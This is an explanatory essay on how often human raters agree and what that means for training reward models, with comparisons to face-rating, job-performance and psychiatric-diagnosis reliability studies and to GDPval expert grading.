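Stiennon and colleagues knew that majority votes were more reliable, but they usually collected only one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. The arithmetic supports this choice. If errors are evenly spread and raters agree 73% of the time, three labels on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits in total, while three labels on the same pair carry 0.71 bits because the later votes partly repeat the first. If the errors are concentrated, repeated votes add even less information about which response is better. Repetition is more useful in a test set, where each label has to serve as a reference.

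For numerical scores, the gain from averaging follows the Spearman–Brown formula, the one applied earlier to nine raters' scores. Rearranged, it gives the number of raters, k, needed to raise a single rater's intraclass correlation of r to a target R:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If a single rater has an intraclass correlation of 0.30, the average of three raters has 0.56, and reaching 0.80 takes ten. If a single rater has 0.50, four raters are enough to reach 0.80. These figures come from the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes that raters' errors are independent. Averaging reduces individual errors but not any bias the raters share.

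An average also preserves how divided the raters were, which a majority vote discards. If ten raters split five to five between two responses, any majority label is arbitrary, but a reward model trained on the share of votes can learn to score the responses equally.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for a reward model?

Researchers often assume that a model cannot match raters more often than raters match each other, though *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) describes this as a heuristic that researchers repeat without proof. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a study of programs that classify the mood of tweets, was that agreement between raters approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. Lv and colleagues used their experts' agreement rate in the same way.

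A model that always picks the more popular response can exceed the agreement rate between raters because, as with the deep-research reports, it never picks the minority's choice. If a share s of raters prefers the popular response, the model matches a random rater more often than a second rater would, by (1 − s)(2s − 1). When s is 80%, the model matches 80% of the time and the second rater 68%. The advantage is zero only when raters are unanimous or evenly split, so the agreement rate is a ceiling only if every pair of responses splits raters in one of those two ways.

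The highest score a model can reach also depends on what it has to predict. If raters agree 73% of the time, the best possible match with a single rater ranges from 73% when errors are concentrated to 84% when they are evenly spread. Against a majority of three raters, the upper figure rises to 93%. Where a correct answer exists, a model that always found it would still seem wrong on 16% of pairs when tested against single labels that are 84% accurate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* proves that, under its assumptions, accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on accuracy against the truth.

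In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran a large set of simulations and found that a model can beat the agreement rate, especially when the raters are noisy and apply different standards. They also cite earlier work in which many real systems did so.

The evidence from reward models is weaker. On the smaller model's summaries, OpenAI's reward model matched raters 70.8% of the time, while raters matched each other 68.6% of the time. It matched researchers 78.0% of the time, while researchers matched each other 73.4% of the time. Both differences are within the margin of error. InstructGPT's reward model matched its raters about as often as they matched each other, but that rate isn't the limit for a model. If the errors in those labels were evenly spread, a perfect predictor would have matched the raters about 84%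 of the time.

OpenAI's summary study gives another reason to doubt that labels limited reward models. Across models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, doubling model size raised it by about 1.8, and the largest models were still improving.

Perfect labels would not guarantee a perfect reward model either. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, in which each prompt had one right response. For each prompt, an ideal rater compared the right response with two randomly chosen wrong ones, and never with the other five. The resulting reward model was far from correct, which they attribute to the missing comparisons and to disturbances during training. An agreement rate can therefore underestimate what is possible and still overestimate what a project will achieve.

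### Training on disputed pairs

Removing disputed pairs can make a reward model less accurate, even though they carry little information. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to mark how confident they were in each choice, then found the confidence level at which each rater's labels should match the researchers' labels 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training than those above it, but including them made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help either. These results are expected, since a label with 60% agreement still carries 0.15 bits, and deleting it gains nothing unless a better label replaces it.

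Gooding and Mansoor kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the agreement. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the OpenAI data. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs.

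The model trained on a range of agreement levels learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The one trained on the most disputed pairs was clearly the worst, and its scores also matched expert ratings of news summaries poorly. The table gives the rank correlation between the expert ratings and the scores from the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

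| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model learned most about factual consistency from high-agreement pairs, and most about coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge, from the mixed set. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models mainly learn superficial differences from pairs with an obvious winner. Lv and colleagues gave a similar reason for keeping only strong reports in their dataset.

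The safest conclusion from the experiment is that training only on easy pairs lowers performance somewhat, and training only on disputed pairs lowers it much more. The experiment doesn't show that disagreement is useful in itself. The test pairs were a random sample, so they resembled the mixed and random training sets more than the two extreme ones, which would favour models trained on a mixture. The random sample also had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set.

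### Training on labels with deliberate errors

Researchers can study noise more directly by flipping labels on purpose. If a share P of raters prefers A, and software flips a random fraction η of all labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes (1 − η)P + η(1 − P). With P at 80% and one label in five flipped, that share falls to 68%, and A's fitted lead drops from about 1.4 points to 0.75. With enough data, random flips shrink the differences between scores but leave their order unchanged until half of the labels are flipped.

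*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found roughly this pattern in the data Anthropic collected for its helpful and harmless assistant. These labels were noisy to begin with: 50 online workers Wu recruited matched them only 56.1% of the time. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on copies of the data with up to half of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped, but the gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving when 16% were flipped. The larger model's gap halved at 33%.

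Accuracy on test pairs can therefore miss damage that appears when a reward model is used to choose responses. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and vanished at 50%. Even then, the scores the model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from more responses. Length also had more influence on the scores of models trained on noisier labels. At 50%, where the labels were pure noise, the model still tended to score longer responses higher.

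Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of harm in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained reward models on the Anthropic dialogues and on Reddit summaries, used each one to pick the best of 20 responses, and had GPT-5 compare the pick with the language model's default response. The last column shows results for a training method that corrects for flipped labels.

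| Language model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

The share of comparisons that the chosen response won fell by 2 to 8 percentage points when 20% of the labels were flipped, and by 10 to 20 points when 40% were flipped. With direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, the share fell by 5 to 9 points at 20% and by 16 to 19 at 40%.

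If two raters agree 72% of the time, as OpenAI's did on summaries, flipping 20% of their labels at random would lower their agreement to about 58%. Flipping 40% would lower it to about 51%, and the information in each label would fall from 0.35 bits to about 0.01. Yet the ordinary reward models trained on summaries with 40% of labels flipped picked winning responses 63% to 69% of the time. Many very weak labels can add up to a useful signal, but they don't always do so, since the Qwen model's picks on dialogues lost more often than they won.

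The correction in the last column assumes that, without noise, everyone would prefer the same response. Wang and colleagues found that the correction improved results even with no added flips, which suggests that the original labels contain errors it can undo. But if 20% of people really prefer B, treating their votes as errors makes A's lead look larger than it is.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

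Many systems now learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where a program grades each attempt, and grading errors raise the same question in a simpler form. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses these errors using Youden's index, the rate at which a grader accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, learning reaches the same end point whenever the index is above zero, and noise mainly slows it down. At zero nothing improves, and below zero the system learns to produce wrong solutions. In their experiments with a small model learning to write Python code, the direction of learning changed at the predicted point.

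For a grader with the same accuracy p on good and bad solutions, the index is 2p − 1. Under the independent-error model, raters who agree 73% of the time would have an index of about 0.68, and raters who agree 53% of the time, about 0.24. Both are above zero, so by this account either group's labels could eventually train the same model.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset and found that eight were right. They then removed 16% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong. A model trained on these scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded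 only for putting its answer in the required format. When half of the answers were wrong, none of the five more advanced training algorithms they tested closed the gap.

They found that ordinary human mistakes did similar harm. Of 600 sampled exercises in turning questions into database queries, 372 had errors, which the researchers corrected by hand. Five models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones.

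The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. In Rad and colleagues' model, each attempt has its own chance of being misgraded, so errors cancel over many attempts. A wrong answer key misgrades every attempt at the same problem in the same way. For that problem, the index is below zero and more training makes performance worse.

Preference data can contain both kinds of error. A tired rater's slip on one pair has little effect, because the reward model also learns from thousands of similar pairs. If raters make the same mistake on all of those pairs, the model learns it. In an extreme example from Wu's experiments, flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs. Flipping the same number of labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, with 23% of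 preferences reversed.

Real errors are probably concentrated in close pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model the chance of a flipped label as depending on the pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also links disagreement to complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong, compared with under 4% in another human-labelled dataset. But raters who guess on a close pair choose the worse response only about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every close pair in the selected group. Guessing makes the labels uninformative, while consistent reversal trains the model on a wrong rule. An agreement rate cannot distinguish between the two.

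## How much do people agree in psychology's rating studies?

Two people's ratings of the same faces for attractiveness or trustworthiness usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.6. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at about 0.5 to 0.65. In psychiatry, kappa between two clinicians ranges from zero for some diagnoses to nearly 0.8 for others. People in these studies disagree often, as raters of language-model answers do. Papers on faces regularly report agreement of 0.95, but that figure is for the average of a whole panel of raters.

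### Panel averages and single raters

In a typical study of attractiveness, every rater scores every face, and the researchers analyse each face's average score. They usually report Cronbach's alpha (a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha), which estimates how well these averages would correlate with the averages from a second panel of the same size. A large panel can have a high Cronbach's alpha even if its members agree only loosely.

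Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that psychologists had misread high alphas as proof that people share the same taste in faces. In his first experiment, 30 raters scored photographs of 77 faces from 1 to 7, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.95. The Spearman–Brown formula, solved for a single rater, converts this panel figure into the expected correlation between two raters:

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.95 / (30 − 29 × 0.95) = 0.39

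Hönekopp also measured that correlation directly. It was 0.40 in one session and 0.39 in another, so the conversion works well here.

With enough raters, almost any level of agreement produces a high Cronbach's alpha. Hönekopp calculated that 80 raters whose scores correlate at only 0.10 would reach an alpha of 0.90. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked ten students to rate how much various celebrities looked like the student's own mother or father. The students had different parents, so they had little reason to agree. For celebrities they did not recognise, the average correlation between two students was 0.08, but alpha was 0.48. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 100 such students would reach about 0.90. Their averages would reliably measure something, perhaps how ordinary a face looks, but would carry very little information about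 any one student's parents.

The same gap appears with photographs of other subjects. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of a large set of images. The average ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but the average rank correlation between two individuals was 0.40, and for a few pairs it was negative.

Panel reliability is the right figure when a researcher wants to know which features make a face attractive to people on average, but not when each item has only one rating, as was the case for most of OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons.

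### Shared taste, private taste and noise

A correlation of 0.40 between two raters can mean that their tastes are steady but different, or that both are erratic. If a rater gives a face 6 when everyone else gives it 4, one round of ratings cannot show whether she likes that face or was careless. If she gives it 6 again later, taste is the more likely explanation. Hönekopp therefore had his raters score the same faces again a week later, in a new random order. Each rater's two sets of scores correlated at 0.74 on average, far above the 0.40 between different raters.

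With two rounds of ratings, he could split each score into five parts:

score = overall average + face + rater + rater's own response to that face + noise

The face term is how much raters in general prefer one face to the rest, and its variance measures shared taste. The rater term is how generous a person is with scores overall. The private taste term is a person's lasting tendency to like a particular face more or less than other people do. Noise is whatever changes between the two rounds. With only one round, we can't separate private taste from noise.

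Hönekopp ran the experiment three times with different faces and raters.

| Share of the variance in scores | 30 white raters, 77 white faces | 31 raters and 60 faces, Asian, Black and white | 100 students, 54 white faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 34.0% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
| Private taste | 32.7% | 33.3% | 25.8% |
| Raters' overall generosity | 12.6% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| Noise and changes between sessions | 20.6% | 25.3% | 22.8% |

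Shared and private taste were about equally strong. With noise and generosity excluded, private taste made up 49%, 56% and 44% of what remained in the three experiments. If generosity counts as taste, those figures rise to 57%, 65% and 57%. Whether it should count is unclear, because someone who scores every face low may dislike the faces or may just avoid high numbers. In the third experiment, raters who gave lower scores also tended to look at the faces for less time, which suggests that some of the difference in generosity reflects taste. This matters little in a preference comparison, because a rater's generosity applies equally to both responses and cancels out.

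Dividing the correlation between raters by the correlation between each rater's own earlier and later scores gives a rough estimate of how much stable taste is shared. For the first experiment, this is 0.40 / 0.74 = 0.54, close to the 51% from the full analysis. If raters had matched their own earlier scores no better than they matched one another, the ratio would have been 1, and all of the stable taste would have been shared, even with a correlation between raters of only 0.40.

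The proportions also depend on the faces. Hönekopp repeated the analysis on the half of the faces with middling average scores, and then on the half with the highest and lowest. Averaged over the three experiments, private taste made up 84% of stable taste for the middling faces and 35% for the others. The variance due to private taste was nearly the same in both halves (0.64 and 0.68), but the variance due to shared taste was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the others. People still preferred some faces to others when average attractiveness was similar, but those preferences were mostly private. If the same holds for text, datasets that pair two strong responses, as Lv and colleagues' does, will record a good deal of private taste.

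Kramer and colleagues applied the method to other first impressions. For each of six traits, ten students at the University of York rated 200 celebrity photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them again in the same session. Half of the celebrities were famous only in their own countries, and the students recognised none of these. The correlations below are for these unfamiliar faces, and most are square roots of the published percentages.

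| Trait | Correlation between two raters | Shared part of stable judgment, unfamiliar faces | Shared part, familiar faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine or feminine appearance | 0.79 | 79% | 86% |
| Age | 0.76 | 82% | 87% |
| Attractiveness | 0.61 | 69% | 58% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.46 | 59% | 45% |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 45% | 56% |
| Resemblance to the rater's parent | 0.08 | 18% | 20% |

Students mostly agreed about age and masculinity, but about half of what was stable in their judgments of trustworthiness and dominance was private to each student. Which of those two traits had the larger private share means little with only ten raters each, and the order reverses between unfamiliar and familiar faces. Students also gave both rounds of ratings in one session, so they may have remembered some of their first scores, which would make them look more self-consistent and make private taste look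 stronger. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* supports the general pattern. Shared standards outweighed private ones for a face's apparent gender, age, health and attractiveness, the reverse was true for dominance, and the two counted about equally for competence, trustworthiness and friendliness.

Published estimates of shared taste can differ widely depending on whether researchers square the correlation between raters. Kramer and colleagues squared it and got 37% for the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, much less than the 69% in the table. But if each score is shared taste plus independent private taste and noise, the correlation is already the shared fraction of the variance, and squaring it gives too low a figure. The unsquared figure, 61%, is lower than 69% mainly because its total variance includes noise.

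Private taste appears to come largely from experience. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a 2015 twin study led by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer. Even identical twins disagreed about faces, mostly because of experiences unique to each person. The researchers estimated that a person's preferences for faces agree about 50% with other people's. This figure is close to Hönekopp's result, but it describes a share of taste rather than an agreement rate.

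Whether a taste counts as private also depends on who else is on the panel. A 2007 study by Bronstad and Russell, summarised in Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008), found that friends and relatives agree about faces more than strangers do. In Hönekopp's mixed panel, faces averaged 3.5 from raters of the same race and 3.3 from other raters. A preference common to one family or ethnic group counts as private if the panel is mixed, and as shared if everyone on the panel belongs to that group. A company that recruits similar raters can therefore get high agreement because of a taste that its users do not have.

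### Supervisors' ratings of job performance

Agreement about job performance matters to psychologists because they judge a hiring test by how well its scores predict supervisors' later ratings, and unreliable ratings make any test look worse than it is. To correct for this, they divide the observed correlation between scores and ratings by the square root of the ratings' reliability.

The usual value for the reliability of one supervisor's rating of overall job performance is 0.52, from Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt's meta-analysis, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). The estimate combines 40 samples totaling 14,650 people (Shen, 2014). Correcting for this reliability raises an observed correlation of 0.30 between test and ratings to 0.30 / √0.52 = 0.42. Employees' colleagues agreed with one another less than supervisors did. In every comparison, agreement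 between raters was also lower than each rater's self-consistency, as it was for faces. Viswesvaran and colleagues warned researchers against using self-consistency in place of agreement between raters, which would make the correction too small.

Some psychologists have argued that 0.52 is too low, and newer evidence supports them. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) covers 132 samples and reports 0.65. Its weighting method stops a few large studies from dominating the average, which may explain part of the rise. With the new figure, the same test's corrected correlation would be 0.37 instead of 0.42. The meta-analysis also found less agreement in ratings of managers (0.57) than of other employees (0.68), and it recommends using a figure for the type of job instead of one overall average.

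These figures are all for a single rater, which is the relevant case in most workplaces because few employees have a panel of supervisors. If single-rater reliability is 0.52, averaging the ratings of two independent supervisors would raise it to only 0.68.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis. Before its fifth edition came out in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested proposed diagnoses at 11 academic hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for the 23 diagnoses with enough patients. The clinicians' agreement, measured by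 kappa, was at least 0.40 for 14 diagnoses, between 0.20 and 0.39 for six, and lower for three.

Agreement was high for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia (kappa 0.78), and for post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). For schizophrenia, kappa was 0.46, equivalent to 73% agreement on a balanced preference comparison. It was only 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, two of the most common diagnoses, and zero for a proposed new category that mixed anxiety and depression. Agreement also varied by place. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

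These kappas are hard to compare with an agreement rate because the diagnoses were not equally common. If a share p of patients gets a diagnosis and kappa is κ, the two clinicians agree on a share 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − κ) of patients. When one clinician makes the diagnosis, the other makes it too with probability p + κ(1 − p). Applying the two formulas to results from individual sites gives the last two columns below.

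| Diagnosis and site | Share of patients with diagnosis | Kappa | Agreement rate | Chance that a second clinician confirms the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 85% | 82% |
| Schizophrenia, Toronto | 37% | 0.50 | 77% | 69% |
| Major depression, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 65% | 52% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder, Philadelphia | 20% | 0.20 | 74% | 36% |
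| Mild traumatic brain injury, Houston | 8% | 0.36 | 91% | 41% |

Pairs of clinicians in Philadelphia agreed on whether a patient had generalised anxiety disorder 74% of the time, slightly more often than InstructGPT's training raters agreed about answers. But in most of those agreements, both clinicians judged that the patient didn't have the disorder. When one clinician did diagnose it, a second would have confirmed the diagnosis only about a third of the time.

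The kappas in the 2013 DSM-5 trials were lower than those in the trials of the third edition, published in 1980. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists values from that edition of 0.72 overall and 0.81 for schizophrenia. It also notes that researchers in the 1970s called only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas those who ran the 2013 trials called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the 2013 results were published, objected to lowering the standard and pointed out that researchers in a study of children's skin lesions had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

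Part of the decline comes from a stricter test. In the earlier trials, both clinicians rated the same interview for about a third of the patients. In the 2013 trials, they always interviewed patients separately. As Psychiatric News explained before the results came out, this method also picks up differences in how a patient presents from day to day. The 2013 trials also kept patients with several disorders, which Regier and colleagues say can lower agreement. In their example, one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another attributes all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress, so they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three.

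In 2025, Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries two of nine written case descriptions each and asked them to pick diagnoses from a list of 30. After the researchers merged closely related diagnoses, two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. Changes in the patient cannot explain the disagreement, because both doctors read the same description.

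This is the closest parallel in psychiatry to a preference comparison, since all raters read the same text. The chance-corrected agreement is almost the same as for preference raters who agree 73% of the time, although the raw rates are 18 points apart. The doctors may still have been less accurate, since raters with more options can make more mistakes and still reach the same kappa. They matched the reference diagnoses 66% of the time, where the researchers and senior psychiatrists had agreed on those diagnoses beforehand. The estimated accuracy for preference raters is 84% if their errors are independent and evenly spread.

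The doctors' disagreement was concentrated in some of the cases, so their overall alpha of 0.48 can be a poor guide to agreement on a single case. On one case, 94% diagnosed bipolar disorder, so two doctors would agree at least 88% of the time. On another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% chose schizophrenia, so two doctors would agree about 39% of the time.

Reviews of the wider literature give higher figures. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) combined 93 studies and found average kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders. Post-traumatic stress disorder had the lowest average, although it was among the most reliable diagnoses in the 2013 trials. The studies differed so much that ranking disorders by reliability has little value. Weiyi Xie and colleagues at McMaster University reviewed 46 studies in which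 patients had a standardised interview twice, with the interviewer following a set procedure. The average kappa was 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses*. It was 0.72 for substance use disorders, 0.65 for mental disorders, and 0.55 for psychoses unrelated to mood.

Gizmodo's *Gold Standard for Mental Health Diagnosis May Leave Patients Miscategorized* reported these kappas as percentages of matching cases and described the result for psychoses as basically 50/50. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a kappa of 0.72 means agreement on at least 86% of patients, and 0.55 means at least 77%.

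### Correlations and preference comparisons on one scale

A correlation between two people's scores and an agreement rate on pairs of answers are different statistics, but one can be converted into the other under certain conditions. Suppose two raters' scores follow bell curves and correlate at r. If a researcher picks two items at random and asks which is better, the raters will choose the same one with probability

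1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. The table applies this to some of the single-rater correlations above.

| What people rated | Correlation between two raters | Expected agreement rate on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance of unfamiliar faces, Kramer and colleagues | 0.37 | 62% |
| Attractiveness of faces, Hönekopp's first experiment | 0.40 | 63% |
| Trustworthiness of unfamiliar faces, Kramer and colleagues | 0.46 | 65% |
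| Job performance, 1996 meta-analysis | 0.52 | 67% |
| Attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, Kramer and colleagues | 0.61 | 71% |
| Job performance, 2024 meta-analysis | 0.65 | 73% |
| Masculine or feminine appearance, Kramer and colleagues | 0.79 | 79% |

On this scale, the 73% agreement typical of preference datasets corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. People who compare language-model answers therefore agree about as often as two supervisors would when choosing the better of two random employees, and more often than Hönekopp's raters would about faces.

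The match is only approximate because preference datasets do not contain random pairs. The two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, often come from similar models, and may already have passed a quality filter, so they are harder to tell apart than two employees drawn from a whole workforce. Raters who agree on 73% of these pairs might agree more often if the answers varied as much as the employees do. The panel figures of 0.95 and above cannot be compared with a preference agreement rate, and the kappas for rare diagnoses can be compared only if the reader also knows how common each diagnosis was.

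Preference comparisons can also be split into shared and private taste. If a is the agreement rate between raters, s is their self-consistency, and each response is equally likely to win, the shared part of their stable preferences is (2a − 1) / (2s − 1). At 73% agreement, all of their stable preferences are shared if self-consistency is also 73%, but only 58% is shared if self-consistency is 90%. In the first case the remaining disagreement is noise, while in the second much of it is lasting differences in taste, which more careful rating would not remove. To calculate the split, a developer would need at least two raters to each judge the same pairs twice.

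## How does agreement change as the task gets harder?

A comparison can be hard because the two pieces of work are nearly equal in quality, or because one is much better in a way that takes hours or special knowledge to notice. Raters disagree in both cases, but their disagreement does much harm only in the second, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal pieces means only a small loss in quality.

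### Close in quality or costly to check

The Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models can quantify the difference. Suppose each answer has a true quality, measured in points, and a rater who can check both answers chooses between them with the probabilities the formula gives. The average loss per choice is the quality gap times the probability of picking the worse answer.

| Comparison | Gap in quality | Chance of picking the better answer | Agreement rate | Average loss per choice |
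|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, easy to check | 4 points | 98% | 96% | 0.07 points |
| Small gap, easy to check | 0.2 points | 55% | 50% | 0.09 points |
| Large gap, rater cannot check and guesses | 4 points | 50% | 50% | 2 points |

The last two comparisons have the same agreement rate, but the loss is about 22 times as large when the rater cannot check. When raters can check, the average loss under this formula peaks at 0.28 points, where the gap is about 1.3 points and the agreement rate is 66%. When they have to guess, the loss is half the gap, however large the gap is.

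Disagreement over two nearly equal answers may be harmless, but it still wastes money, because labeling them costs as much as labeling any other pair and yields almost no information. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), raters could say whether a chatbot's reply made sense but struggled to rank two replies that both did. The researchers concluded that forcing a ranking adds noise and lowers agreement, so they asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each reply instead.

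### Summaries of Reddit posts

In the OpenAI summarization study, where summaries were easy to check, agreement fell as the options got closer in quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They considered a summary good if, in their own judgment, it conveyed the post faithfully to someone who could not read it. They hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

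In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to match the researchers' judgments. New raters practised on a shared set of summaries, sometimes with immediate feedback on which one the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough stayed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. For each pair, a rater first wrote what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities, and then compared the two on a nine-point scale.

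The study compared raters with researchers on pairs of summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, leaving out any pair that either person called equal. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that raters were more reliable than the researchers who had trained them.

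The choice of pairs made a larger difference. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a summary from a model trained on demonstrations with the poster's own. Chance agreement is 50%, so these rates give kappas of 0.30 and 0.60. If errors are independent and evenly spread, a label on the easiest pairs carries 0.49 bits, about twice the 0.23 bits of a label on the hardest.

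Reinforcement learning probably makes a model's summaries more alike in quality, because it pushes all of them toward what the reward model scores highly. If so, successful training makes the next round of labels less informative. More than 8,600 of the study's 64,832 comparisons paired two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning.

Checking a summary only requires rereading a short post, so most of the disagreement probably came from close calls rather than hidden errors. Some of it came from how people weighed different merits. The instructions listed six, starting with capturing the essence of the post and ending with style. Those near the top carried more weight, but there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. The researchers published one disputed pair of summaries to show how accuracy can conflict with coverage.

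Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other, which suggests that few of their disagreements came from fixed differences in taste. However, the figure doesn't measure independent agreement, since one researcher may have persuaded the other or given way.

The labels were good enough to train on despite the disagreement. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with them to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on demonstrations. Part of the improvement came from the longer summaries that models trained on the labels wrote.

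### Professional work in GDPval

Professional work is much more expensive to check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built from the real work of people in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted manual for handling reservations.

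OpenAI had experts grade the work on 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. Each grader worked in the relevant occupation. Graders received the request and its reference files, ranked unlabelled work by a human professional and by AI models, and explained their choices in writing. Grading a comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes the first time a grader saw a task. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

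The experts' agreement came to 70.8%, but this is not an ordinary agreement rate. Each verdict H is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average over pairs of graders of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two matching verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. If graders guess and the three outcomes are equally common, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three of them match, four pair a tie with a preference, and two are opposite, so the expected score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 9, or about 56%. More generally, if a share t of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly between the two preferences, the expected score from guessing is (1 + t²) / 2, which is 50% when there are no ties.

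Corrected for chance, the 70.8% agreement among GDPval's graders becomes 0.34 if wins, losses and ties are equally common, and 0.42 if there are no ties. The experts who compared deep-research reports reached 0.43 without ties, so GDPval's graders agreed about as much at best.

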